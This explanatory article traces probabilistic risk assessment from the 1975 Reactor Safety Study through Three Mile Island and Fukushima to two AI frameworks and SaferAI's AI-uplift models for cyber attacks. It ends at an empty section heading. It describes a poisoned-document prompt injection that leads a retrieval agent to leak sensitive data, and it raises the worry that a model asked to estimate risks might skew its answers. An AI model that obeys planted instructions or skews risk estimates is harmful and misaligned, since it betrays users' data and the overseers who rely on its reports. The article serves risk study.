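# Probabilistic risk assessment for catastrophic AI harms

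## The 1975 Reactor Safety Study and how the method works

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method that lists the ways a system can cause harm and estimates how likely and how severe each is. Engineers use it for very rare accidents. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from last year's crashes, but there have been too few reactor meltdowns to estimate their risk that way. PRA breaks the disaster into smaller events that have records, such as a stuck valve or a power cut. Since 2025 several groups have tried to apply the method to advanced AI, whose worst possible harms also lack a track record. This kind of work is modeled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) of American nuclear reactors, which engineers usually call by its document number, WASH-1400.

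Six years later, in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) defined a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The answers fill a table in which each row lists a scenario, its probability and its damage, and the risk is the whole table. Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common shorthand that risk is probability times consequence. That product is the same for one certain death and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths, though few people would treat them alike. Paté-Cornell (2025) still builds on their definition.

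They also distinguished frequency, which comes from repeated trials, from probability, which measures how confident someone is. You can report a frequency if you have plenty of data, but they argued that otherwise probability is the only tool left, so a shortage of data is a reason to use it. The logic is reasonable, but the confidence may still be misplaced.

### Fault trees and event trees

Suppose a reactor's emergency cooling system has two pumps. Either pump can provide enough cooling on its own, but both run off the same electricity supply. What is the chance that cooling fails when the operators need it?

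A fault tree is a diagram that works backward from an unwanted event to the combinations of causes that could produce it. In this example, the event at the top is "cooling fails". Below it is an OR gate, which means that any one of the causes beneath it is enough, in this case a power failure or a pump failure. Pump failure has an AND gate beneath it because both pumps have to fail. The analyst multiplies the probabilities at an AND gate and adds them at an OR gate. Adding slightly overcounts the cases where both causes occur, but the error is trivial when the probabilities are small.

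Suppose each pump fails with probability 0.01 and the power fails with probability 0.0005. Both pumps fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Adding 0.0005 for the power gives a total of 0.0006. Most of the danger comes from the power supply, so a third pump would be a poor use of money.

An event tree works in the opposite direction, from a first event through the success or failure of each safeguard to the possible outcomes. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and the probability that cooling then fails is 0.0006. The branch where cooling fails has a frequency of 0.001 × 0.0006 per year, or about 6 times in 10 million years. A real tree has more forks. In the simplified example that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission printed for a large pipe break, four safeguards follow the break: electric power, emergency core cooling, the equipment that removes radioactivity from the air, and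 the containment building. Four forks make sixteen paths, but nothing else runs without power, so the analysts could rule out about half of them.

All this multiplying assumes that the failures are independent, and often they aren't. A common-cause failure is the failure of several safeguards for one shared reason, which makes their joint failure more likely than multiplication suggests. For example, a technician might have fitted the same wrong seal to both pumps. Suppose a tenth of pump failures have a shared cause. Then there is a 0.001 chance that both pumps fail together for that reason. The other nine tenths are still independent and add 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.00008. With the power supply included, cooling now fails with a probability of about 0.0016, and the pipe break leads to failed cooling about 16 times in 10 million years instead of 6. The second pump now makes losing all pumping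 about nine times less likely, instead of a hundred times. The assumed share of one tenth affects the result more than almost any other number in the example, and it is also likely to be the number with the fewest records to support it.

### Before and during the study

People had tried this before and given up. In *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, a history published by the regulator, Bartel (2016) traces the idea to a 1953 memorandum by a General Electric statistician at the Hanford weapons reactors in Washington State. The company could not imagine all the paths to failure, and its statisticians and reactor engineers did not know each other's fields. In the 1960s a contractor put the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion per year. At the low end, a reactor would run on average for some 700,000 times the age of the universe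 before a major accident. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, did not rely on these figures and traced much of the error to common causes.

Fault trees came out of aerospace. NASA took up the technique in the 1960s, was disappointed by the very large uncertainties in the results, and, as Bartel recounts, began to back away at about the time the nuclear industry was getting interested. Opponents of nuclear power asked why anyone living near a reactor should trust these estimates if rocket engineers did not.

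In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel asked the Atomic Energy Commission for an unpublished update of an earlier study. The update described alarming consequences but had no credible probabilities for them. The commission refused but, under political pressure, promised a new study instead. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led it from 1972. It took three years, involved 60 people and cost about four million dollars. By the time it was finished, Congress had abolished the commission and given its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

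Rasmussen's team analyzed two plants in detail and used them to represent all the large reactors then in use. They extended each fault tree down to the kinds of failure that had a historical record: faulty pumps, valves and pipes, operator mistakes, and botched maintenance. A few hundred reactor-years of experience was too little to estimate most of those failure rates, so the team took them largely from conventional power stations and chemical works. Many of the rates were uncertain by a factor of 10 or 100, and a few by 1,000. The team used a computer to draw values repeatedly from these ranges and measure how much the final answer varied.

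Where the team lacked even borrowed data, it used judgment, as it did for earthquakes. A core melt would generally need two safety systems to fail, and the team put the chance that a design-strength earthquake would damage any one system at 0.001. The chance of both failing would then be one in a million if the failures were independent and one in a thousand if they always happened together. The team did not know which was nearer the truth, so it took the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, 0.00003, and allowed for an error of a factor of 30 either way. Anyone can see what the team assumed, but the resulting estimate is close to a guess.

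The Reactor Safety Study's main estimate was one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. With the 100 reactors that planners expected by about 1980, that meant a one in 200 chance each year of a melt somewhere in the country. The study estimated that most melts would kill nobody outside the plant. It put the chance of an accident causing 1,000 or more early deaths at one in a million per year for all 100 reactors together, about the same as the chance of a meteor killing that many people in an American city. It gave these probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five in each direction.

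The study's more useful finding concerned the pressurized-water reactor, one of the two designs it covered. Small pipe breaks contributed more to the risk of a core melt than the large breaks safety engineers had worried about most. The study estimated that breaks between half an inch and two inches wide would cause a core melt about 2 times in 100,000 reactor-years, compared with roughly 3 times in a million for large breaks. Small breaks are more common, and the high-pressure pumps that deal with them were not much more reliable than the pumps for large ones.

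### The attack and the Lewis review

Critics attacked the Executive Summary, the only part most people read. Its charts compared reactor accidents with plane crashes, dam failures and hurricanes, and made reactors look about 10,000 times less likely to kill large numbers of people. The head of the Atomic Energy Commission had already told Congress that a major accident was as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. Unlike poker odds, the odds given for reactor accidents were not exact. By 1977 Representative Morris Udall was telling the regulator of a "widespread belief" that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty.

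The regulator appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis, including past critics and past defenders of the study. Their report, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), mixes harsh criticism with admiration. The reviewers could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. They were sure that the error bounds were "greatly understated", but could not say by how much. They blamed thin data, poor statistics and the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures. Other errors overstated the risk, since the team had given little credit to operators' ability to improvise in an emergency. Interviewed on television for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were.

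The reviewers nonetheless called the method sound and wanted the regulator to use it more. One of the seven, Frank von Hippel, wrote in a footnote that he doubted anyone could apply it well enough to be highly confident that core melts were much rarer than experience had already shown them to be.

Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* put the 1975 study's original estimate at about 12 times too high, which would make reactors safer than Rasmussen's team had claimed. It also found the error bars too narrow by a factor of 13. The company defended the study and had worked on it, so its view of the central estimate deserves some caution, while its admission about the error bars is more telling.

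In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew any past endorsement of the study's Executive Summary and declared the study's estimate of overall accident risk unreliable, in a policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). This was narrower than the repudiation that newspapers reported, because the commission still supported wider use of PRA. It told its staff that they could use the numbers to compare one accident sequence or design with another, but not as the principal basis for a regulatory decision.

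### What Three Mile Island changed

Ten weeks later, on March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The normal cooling pumps stopped. An unauthorized maintenance procedure had disabled the backup pumps, a clear example of a common-cause failure. Then a relief valve stuck open while the control panel showed it closed, and water drained out of the reactor as it would through a small break. The operators misread their instruments and shut off pumps they needed.

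Rasmussen's team had not modeled that exact sequence, and the plant was a different make from the one they had analyzed. But they had named small breaks and human error as leading contributors to risk, and Lewis's group had complained the year before that the regulator was neglecting both subjects. Rasmussen's team had also estimated that most core melts would do little harm outside the plant, and this one gave the public no significant dose of radiation. As Bartel describes, research on human reliability, fires and earthquakes followed, and in 1995 the commission adopted a policy of using PRA in all regulatory matters as far as methods and data allowed.

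Three Mile Island vindicated the study's ranking of dangers but gave less support to its estimate of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years. Lewis and colleagues had counted some 300 reactor-years of commercial experience with the largest reactors. At the estimated rate, the chance of a melt in that much operation was only about 1.5 percent. A single accident cannot show whether the estimate was right, however, and a fuller study in 1990, with 15 more years of data, arrived at similar results and somewhat safer plants. Robert Budnitz, who had sat on the review group, said in 2015 that the original frequencies were "more or less right".

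The ranking and the documented analysis behind it were both useful to regulators. One sequence in the 1975 study involved two valves in a row that kept reactor water, at 2,250 pounds per square inch, out of pipes built for 600. If the first valve stuck open, nobody would know, and the second would be the only barrier left. A break in those pipes would release radioactivity outside the containment building. The team calculated that testing the valves separately each month would make the accident about 20 times less likely. Lewis's group reported that the affected reactors had dealt with the problem by 1978. The fix would have been sensible even if the estimated frequency, 4 in a million per year, had been off by a factor of ten.

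Writing the assumptions down also lets critics challenge them. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an American advocacy group, criticizes plant risk assessments for assuming that aging does no damage, that reactor vessels cannot fail, and that workers make fewer mistakes than the operating record shows. An engineer can check each of those assumptions against evidence, which is hard to do with a bare assurance that a plant is safe. WASH-1400 itself was hard to check. Lewis's group called it "inscrutable" and found it very difficult to follow any calculation from start to finish. When the staff drafted its successor in 1989, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered a peer review.

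### Fukushima and the missing wave

Lewis's group also noted that no tree can include every path to failure, even with better data. A risk estimate therefore leaves out any failure the analysts did not think of, which is called the completeness problem. Analysts can at most show that the omitted failures probably add little risk. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a last row to the table, labeled "other", and giving it a probability too. The main evidence for that probability would be that nothing in the row had happened yet.

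In March 2011 an earthquake and then a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The operator's own assessments had put core damage at about one in a million per reactor-year at full power. According to the National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014), those assessments covered only failures that began inside the plant, so they left out tsunamis entirely. Rasmussen's team had considered large waves. It dismissed the risk as negligible because designers had to allow for the largest waves they could expect, but that argument depends on the designers' expectations being right.

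The tsunami hazard was already known. Japanese civil engineers had published a method for assessing tsunamis at nuclear plants in 2002 and a draft of a probabilistic version in 2009. The risk assessment left the hazard out, which is a more ordinary failing than the completeness problem and easier to fix.

The operator had also assessed its reactors one at a time. The analysts assumed that a unit that lost all power could borrow some from the unit next door. Units 1, 2 and 3 could not, because the same disaster had hit their neighbors. Unit 5 did get power from a diesel generator still running at Unit 6. As of 2014, only a few American plants had risk assessments that covered floods from outside the plant.

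## The PRA for AI framework of Wisakanto and co-authors

Rasmussen's team could start from failure records for pumps and valves. An AI system has no parts like that, so PRA has to be changed before it can be used on AI. Barrett and Baum (2016) made an early attempt in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, which presents a fault tree for a single event, a catastrophe caused by an AI far more capable than people.

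In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) aim to cover much more. They work at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, an American nonprofit. Their "PRA for AI" framework is a procedure for assessing how a general-purpose AI system could harm people, society or the natural world. Assessors work through a spreadsheet, which turns their estimates into a report card with risk levels from 0 to 9.

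### Why AI needs a different method

Wisakanto and colleagues argue that engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers with known failure rates, but cannot do the same with a neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI. Training produces the network as a whole, and researchers who study its insides still cannot divide it neatly into parts with separate jobs, so nobody can separately measure the failure rate of the part that refuses dangerous requests.

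An AI system can also fail in new ways. The physics that determines how a pump breaks doesn't change from year to year, but developers keep retraining their AI systems, so last year's failure rate may not apply to this year's version. Nobody fully understands how these systems reach decisions, and a system may achieve its goal in a way its designers never expected. Wisakanto and co-authors compare assessing AI risk to modeling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

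The safety engineer Nancy Leveson raised an older objection to PRA that is not about AI. In *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (2004), she argued that traditional methods focus on failures and linear chains of cause and effect, and therefore struggle with software errors, complex human decisions, the organizations that run a system, and accidents in which every component works. A 2025 railway thesis listed by MIT PSAS, a group that uses Leveson's methods, describes accidents of this last kind, which more reliable components would not prevent. A train may depart while a passenger stands undetected between its doors and the platform doors, or a driver may react late because a spoken instruction contradicts a signal.

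### From a list of aspects to a scenario

Assessors first describe the system, fix a time frame such as one year or five, and pick one of 11 protocols that range from a quick scan to a very detailed study. They then go through about 60 "aspects", which are sorted into ten groups within four categories. Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning or using software tools. Domain knowledge is the information it has about risky subjects, such as biology or computer security. Affordances are the surroundings and permissions that let it act, including who can use it and what it can connect to. Impact domains are what the harm affects, which can be individuals, society or the biosphere.

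This list takes the place of a reactor's parts list, but aspects, unlike parts, have no failure rates. Assessors use it to decide where to look, and they still have to work out what could go wrong there.

One technique for doing so is bottleneck analysis. Assessors suppose that one aspect reaches the highest level plausible for this system, hold the others fixed, and consider what new harms become possible. If the aspect is knowledge of biology, for example, they look for harms that only a lack of such knowledge now prevents. Assessors can also apply the technique to changes in an impact domain, such as a society's shared ability to work out what is true. If that ability weakened, an existing AI system could manipulate more people without becoming more capable.

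Assessors also look separately for harms from incompetence and from competence. In one of the authors' examples, a system that misunderstands cause and effect makes disastrous decisions while running a financial market or a nuclear plant. In another, a system skilled at combining knowledge from different fields invents a new scam, which thieves use to steal about $20 million. The authors expect competence to cause the larger harms and point out that standard tests are better at catching incompetence. The two can also combine, as when a system plans very well but does not notice the side effects of its plan.

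Assessors next turn each of these concerns into a risk pathway, the chain of steps from a property of an AI system to a harm in the world. They trace pathways forward with event trees and backward with fault trees. For example, they might trace advanced reasoning forward to an attack on a software weakness and then to a breakdown of critical infrastructure. Working backward, they might start with the manipulation of a whole population, which would require a good model of human psychology, and look for the reasoning skills and knowledge that could produce such a model. Backward tracing can reveal harms that assessors would have missed by starting from the system.

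Wisakanto and colleagues divide a pathway into six elements and illustrate them with a poisoned document. In their example, an AI agent looks things up in a store of documents before it answers.

| Element of the pathway | In the example |
|---|---|
| Source aspect | The agent can add outside documents to its store |
| Hazard next to the source | An attacker can slip in a document with misleading data or hidden instructions |
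| Intermediate step | The agent processes the document and stores it |
| Propagation operator | During a routine query, the agent recalls the corrupted information and acts on it |
| Hazard next to the harm | The agent forwards sensitive data to an outsider |
| Terminal aspect | Individuals' privacy and security, where the harm is a breach of confidentiality |

This chain can cause harm without any part of it failing, because the agent was built to store documents, retrieve them and follow instructions. The framework meets much of Leveson's objection when assessors are listing harms, since they look for harmful successes as well as failures.

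The framework does less well once assessors start estimating. They give each step a probability and combine the steps, so the pathway is still close to the straight line of cause and effect that Leveson criticized. Suppose a company's staff check the agent's work less and less as months go by without a visible leak. The chance of a leak then depends on how long the company has gone without one, and a chain of fixed probabilities cannot represent that. The framework lists feedback-loop mapping as an optional technique but leaves assessors to work the result into their estimate. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) instead applies Leveson's own method of hazard analysis to the most advanced AI systems.

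The propagation operators in the fourth row are the authors' main tool for harms that spread. Each of the 26 operators describes a general way in which a risk can travel or grow. "Accumulation", for instance, means small harms adding up to a large one, and "entrainment" means people coming to depend on a system and finding it hard to stop using it. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system makes biased medical diagnoses. The errors add up, other hospitals adopt similar systems with the same bias, and doctors adapt their practice to the technology, until a whole group of patients gets worse care. An assessor who tested one system in one hospital would miss most of this. The authors want a new method partly because harm can spread through society, but the protocol they recommend for a standard assessment leaves the operators out.

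### Estimating in broad bands

Once assessors have a scenario, they estimate how bad it would be and how likely it is. Measured in deaths, the six severity levels begin at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million. Wisakanto and co-authors got the thresholds above 1 by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers and rounding: 21, then 21 × 34, then 21 × 34 × 55, and so on. The gaps grow because they think harms from AI can cascade from a local incident to a global one.

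The severity table also has columns for money, jobs and other kinds of damage, but the deaths column is the safest to use. The number of people out of work falls from 12 million at level 4 to 15,000 at level 5, which must be a mistake. The $40 billion in damage at level 4 looks like a misprint for $400 billion, since the damage at levels 1, 2, 3 and 5 is about $10 million per death.

The likelihood levels run from 8, for anything more likely than 1 in 10, down to 0, for anything practically impossible. Each step down from level 8 to level 1 is ten times less likely. Level 5 covers odds from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, about the chance that a natural pregnancy produces triplets.

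To reach a likelihood, assessors break the scenario into steps. The paper gives a simplified formula for misuse:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

The vertical bar means "given that". In an invented scenario, someone uses an AI system to attack a country's power grid and kills at least 40,000 people. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that the system is capable of helping, a 0.02 chance that someone then misuses it this way within the time frame, and a 0.05 chance that the attack then does this much harm. The probability is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000, which is likelihood level 5. The severity is level 4, and the authors' table gives this combination a risk level of 5 out of 9.

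If all three inputs were too low by a factor of two, the true odds would be 1 in 250 and the risk level would be 6. If all three were too high by the same factor, the odds would be 1 in 16,000 and the level would be 4. An eightfold error therefore changes the result by only one level in this case, which makes the level stable but less useful for detecting an eightfold change in risk.

Assessors can get some of the inputs from tests. If testers get past a safety filter in 30 percent of their attempts, assessors can use that figure as partial evidence of how likely an attacker is to get around the safeguards, after considering how closely the test resembles the scenario. For many other steps in the scenario, assessors have only their own judgment.

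The bands are deliberately broad because Wisakanto and colleagues think an exact probability for an unprecedented event would be falsely precise. They also argue that decision-makers often don't need one, because a catastrophe can be worth preventing even if its probability is well below 1 percent and uncertain by several orders of magnitude. They prioritize covering many kinds of harm, and would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

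Even with broad bands, assessors can make large errors if they treat related steps as independent. Most current AI risk models treat their inputs this way, which is rarely justified, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report that Wisakanto co-wrote. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Suppose each of those steps has a 0.1 chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that both succeed is 0.01, but if the same underlying skill decides both, it is close to 0.1. This is the problem of common-cause failure again, and here it shifts the estimate by a whole likelihood band. The formula allows for it, because each probability is conditional on the step before, but only if assessors remember to raise the later estimates. Wisakanto and co-authors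 say that better methods are still badly needed for failures that affect several AI systems at once.

### How the report card combines scenarios

After the assessors finish, the spreadsheet looks up a risk level for every scenario. The report card then shows the highest level in each group of aspects and the highest level overall. The authors chose the maximum because an average could hide a few alarming scenarios among many harmless ones.

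That is a good reason not to average scenarios, but it doesn't rule out adding their probabilities. Suppose an assessment finds 100 separate scenarios, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 40,000 people. The report card looks the same as it would if there were only one. If the scenarios are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 100. That is about a hundred times the chance of any single scenario, a difference as wide as two likelihood bands. Reactor analysts do add probabilities. Rasmussen's core-melt estimate was a total for many accident sequences, and it would have been much less useful to a regulator if it had covered only the most likely one.

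Adding up the entries would not be a simple fix, though, because the categories overlap. The authors chose this so that assessors are less likely to miss something, but the same attack on a power grid could appear under computer security knowledge, tool access and infrastructure, and a sum would count it three times. Assessors would first have to sort the scenarios into groups that do not overlap, and the framework has no procedure for that.

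Taking the maximum also tends to make a system look safer. But when team members still disagree after comparing their reasoning, the final result uses the highest of their estimates, to avoid underestimating the risk. It is hard to know which effect is larger, so a reader cannot treat the overall risk level as either cautious or optimistic.

A single risk level hides other differences too. The invented attack on the power grid is rated Level 5, but so is an accident that kills 20 people and has a greater than 1 in 10 chance of happening. Kaplan and Garrick wanted to keep the whole table of scenarios for this reason. The spreadsheet preserves it in a grid that counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood, and in a log of the reasoning behind each scenario. The grid and the log are more informative than the report card, and Wisakanto and co-authors want people to read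 all three together.

The likelihood bands also have a gap between them. Level 1 goes no lower than 1 in 100 million, and level 0 goes no higher than 1 in a trillion. Odds of one in a billion fit neither, even though the authors cite an aviation standard that requires the chance of a catastrophic failure to be below one in a billion per flight hour. An assessor who thinks the odds of a disaster that kills 500 million people are one in a billion has to choose between likelihood level 1, which gives a risk level of 6, and likelihood level 0, which gives a risk level of 0.

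### Too many scenarios and no published assessment

Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the framework. People are bad at distinguishing between very small probabilities, and nobody can check an estimate for an event that has never happened. Assessors may fixate on the examples in the spreadsheet and overlook stranger possibilities. Different teams may reach different results, and a team that would gain from a low score could distort it badly. The method takes a lot of time and expertise, and outsiders may not get enough access to a company's system to apply it well. It also cannot fully account for harms that nobody has thought of, which is the completeness problem that reactor analysts faced. In their comparison of assessment methods, Wisakanto and colleagues rate PRA "high" on most criteria and "low" on enforcing objectivity.

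The framework's breadth also creates a practical problem. SaferAI, a nonprofit that builds its own models of AI risk, prefers to study a few representative scenarios in detail. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, its researchers Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe the PRA for AI framework as systematic but say that it results in a "potentially overwhelming" choice of scenarios. The number of scenarios can grow quickly because standard assessments include a search for harms that arise when two aspects interact. Ten groups of aspects make 45 pairs, which is manageable, but 60 individual aspects make 1,770. Each pair could produce several scenarios, and every scenario needs its own pathway, estimates and written justification.

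Murray and colleagues also contrast the three-part formula with their own practice of estimating every step in a chain of events. The contrast is a little unfair, since the formula is only a simplified example and the framework's assessors are supposed to estimate each step too. But with hundreds of scenarios to assess, many would probably use just the formula.

The team does not seem to have published a worked assessment of a real system, which would show whether the workload is bearable. The current spreadsheet, v0.9.1-alpha, dates from November 2024. PRA for AI's release schedule gave June 2025 as the expected date for the next version and listed a detailed case study among the upcoming features. In November 2025, v0.9.1-alpha was still the version available on the project's home page, PRA for AI's *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*. In February 2026, the page that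 Wisakanto and colleagues maintain for their paper listed only the original preprint. Experts from high-risk industries reviewed the framework during its development. They liked that it traces pathways in both directions, and they recommended that assessors do calibration exercises before they begin. Nobody will know how closely two teams' report cards would agree until they assess the same system separately.

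## SaferAI's cyber-attack models and the shortage of data

SaferAI estimates the damage from a few scenarios in dollars, whereas the PRA for AI framework rates many harms in broad bands. Murray and colleagues divide SaferAI's method into six steps, and SaferAI tried it on nine kinds of cyber attack. For each kind, its researchers estimated a year's damage without AI and then the uplift, which is how much using AI increases an attacker's success, reach or damage.

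All nine models use the same basic formula:

Annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that every step succeeds × damage per success

Suppose 20 gangs each attempt 10 attacks a year, or 200 in all. Each attack has five steps, and the gangs have a 0.6 chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all five is 0.6⁵, or about 0.078, so about 16 attacks succeed. If each successful attack costs the victim $2 million, the annual damage is about $31 million. If AI raises the chance at each step to 0.7, the chance of completing all five rises to 0.168, and the annual damage more than doubles to about $67 million. Defenders can use the same arithmetic, since halving the chance of success at any one step halves the damage.

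### Choosing the attacks and estimating a world without AI

SaferAI first chose which scenarios to model. It sorted attacks by attacker, target and method, which gave 560 possible combinations. It kept nine, favoring attacks that were realistic, common in the past and likely to become easier with AI. They range from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to a state agency that steals missile designs.

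Next, the researchers break each attack into stages. They use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog that sorts hackers' tactics into 14 categories, such as getting into a network and moving between its computers. They include a tactic only if failing at it would stop the attack. This keeps the multiplication simple, but the model leaves out hackers who partly succeed at a stage or find a way around it.

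The third step is to estimate every number as it would be without AI. In SaferAI's most fully documented model, gangs of about ten people attack small and medium-sized companies with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The gangs also steal files and threaten to publish them. Some inputs are based on industry figures. The researchers gave the gangs a 90 percent chance of collecting the files they want, partly because only 17 percent of small businesses encrypt their data. Others are closer to guesses. To count the gangs, the researchers assumed that the main ransomware operators had about 700 partners and that roughly a third of these were ten-person gangs. Their final estimate was 10 gangs that fit the scenario, with a range from 1 to 40.

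With 200 attempts per gang, a 6.4 percent chance of success and about $0.8 million in damage per success, the gangs in the scenario cause $102 million in damage a year. The researchers compared this estimate with recorded ransom payments. If everyone in the ransomware business earned as much as the members of these gangs, victims worldwide would pay about $600 million a year in ransoms, and the recorded total for 2024 was $813 million. This supports the estimate of the gangs' income. But the comparison doesn't test the number of gangs, which cancels out of the calculation and could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the result. It also covers only ransoms, which are a fifth of the estimated damage. The rest is the cost of recovery.

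SaferAI also had outside experts review its inputs. To test whether a reviewer would catch errors, Murray and colleagues sent one of them 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, though a planted error may be easier to spot than a plausible number that is wrong.

### From test scores to uplift

To estimate uplift, the researchers need something measurable about an AI system, so in the fourth step they looked at more than 20 benchmarks, or standard tests, and chose two. Cybench consists of tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench consists of real software flaws that companies had offered rewards for finding. SaferAI ran its simulations in October 2025, using top scores of 55 percent on Cybench and 12.5 percent on BountyBench. AI systems have become much better at hacking since then,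 so the results for the best available AI are out of date.

The benchmarks only loosely match the attacks. Neither tests persuasion, for example, so the researchers linked success at extortion to Cybench because it includes encryption tasks. The method also assumes that an AI system that can solve one task can solve every easier one, which isn't true of real systems. The best agent on BountyBench had found five flaws, which the researchers ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. They treated this result as equivalent to a hypothetical system finding the 14 easiest flaws and no others. According to Jackson and colleagues, whose report draws on a workshop of 22 experts, benchmarks are most useful for showing that an ability exists and are much weaker evidence of how often people would use it or how much harm would follow.

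The fifth step relates test scores to real attacks through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting and combining experts' probability estimates. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part in a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then revise their estimates. In a typical question, SaferAI asked how likely a gang would be to complete a certain stage of an attack if it had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. Experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two.

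The ransomware model alone required 50 of these answers from each expert. SaferAI therefore used human experts only for that model and had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, make the estimates for the other eight. It prompted Claude to answer as five characters, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

Finally, SaferAI runs a Monte Carlo simulation, repeatedly drawing values from the estimated ranges, as Rasmussen's team did with its failure rates.

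### What the models found

These are the estimates for ransomware attacks on smaller companies, using the language model's answers:

| AI available to the gangs | Low estimate (5th percentile) | Most likely annual damage | High estimate (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| A system that solves the hardest tasks SaferAI selected | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

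The more capable system roughly doubles the most likely figure, but the high estimate in the first row is about 200 times the low one. That range is too wide to be much use for estimating annual damage. The comparison between the rows may be more reliable, because some of the uncertainty, such as the initial number of gangs, affects both. SaferAI calls its results illustrative and advises against basing decisions directly on them without further validation.

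The best AI of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs, where it could write personalized emails. No single factor explained all the increases. Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by a leading state. The language model's explanation was that unreliable tools would hinder skilled hackers. But the fall was partly a statistical artifact. Some of the original ranges were lopsided, with a small chance of very high values that pulled up the average. The language model often replaced them with narrower, more even ranges, which can lower the average even if the best guess stays the same.

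The human experts expected much more uplift than the language model did, in some cases more than ten times as much. Their estimates of the chance of completing a stage differed from the model's by only 6 percent on average, but the model's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. If three inputs are each 70 percent too low, their product is 37 times too low. If the human experts are right, the results for the other eight scenarios are probably too low as well.

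They are not obviously right, though. The human experts also disagreed most about quantities. Some thought AI would bring in new gangs, while others pointed out that the main barrier to joining the ransomware business is not technical. LockBit, a large ransomware group, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, for example.

Language models do have a good record on some other forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that an AI model matched superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, on the institute's ForecastBench test in July 2026. Jackson and colleagues note that ForecastBench does not yet cover the technical questions that matter most for AI risk. They also worry about circularity, since the systems making the estimates are the same kind as those being assessed. A more capable system might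 recognize the purpose of the questions and skew its answers. Human experts can be biased too, but they don't all share the same training data.

### The data objection

The most common objection to probabilistic risk assessment for AI is that there isn't enough data. Testing cannot supply enough if the failure is very rare. If a system has a true failure rate of p, its chance of getting through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n. After 3,000 such trials, the bound is still about 1 in 1,000. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a billion, testers would need about three billion trials without a failure, under realistic conditions. Littlewood and Strigini, and separately Butler and Finelli, argued in 1993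 that testing alone therefore cannot establish the extremely low failure rates that people expect of safety-critical software.

Cyber attacks are common, but data on them is incomplete because criminals don't publish their failures and victims often hide attacks to protect their reputations. Records of an attack also rarely show whether AI played a part. Jackson and colleagues expect this to get worse as AI becomes a routine tool, because researchers will find it harder to identify attacks made without AI, which are the baseline for measuring uplift.

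The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that subjective estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to guide policy. They mainly criticize estimates of the chance of human extinction, for which there are no past cases to count. Forecasts of smaller catastrophes also vary widely. The Forecasting Research Institute had four AI models estimate the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent, with a median of 6 percent. Human experts gave 2 percent on a similar question. Nobody can say which figure is best, and some policies that make sense if the chance is 7.5 percent may not if it is 1.5 percent.

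The objection is weaker for ransomware, where researchers at least have records of payments and recovery costs. It still applies to the most important part of SaferAI's models, the link between a benchmark score and a criminal's chance of success, because no existing data could determine what that link is.

### Does breaking the problem down help?

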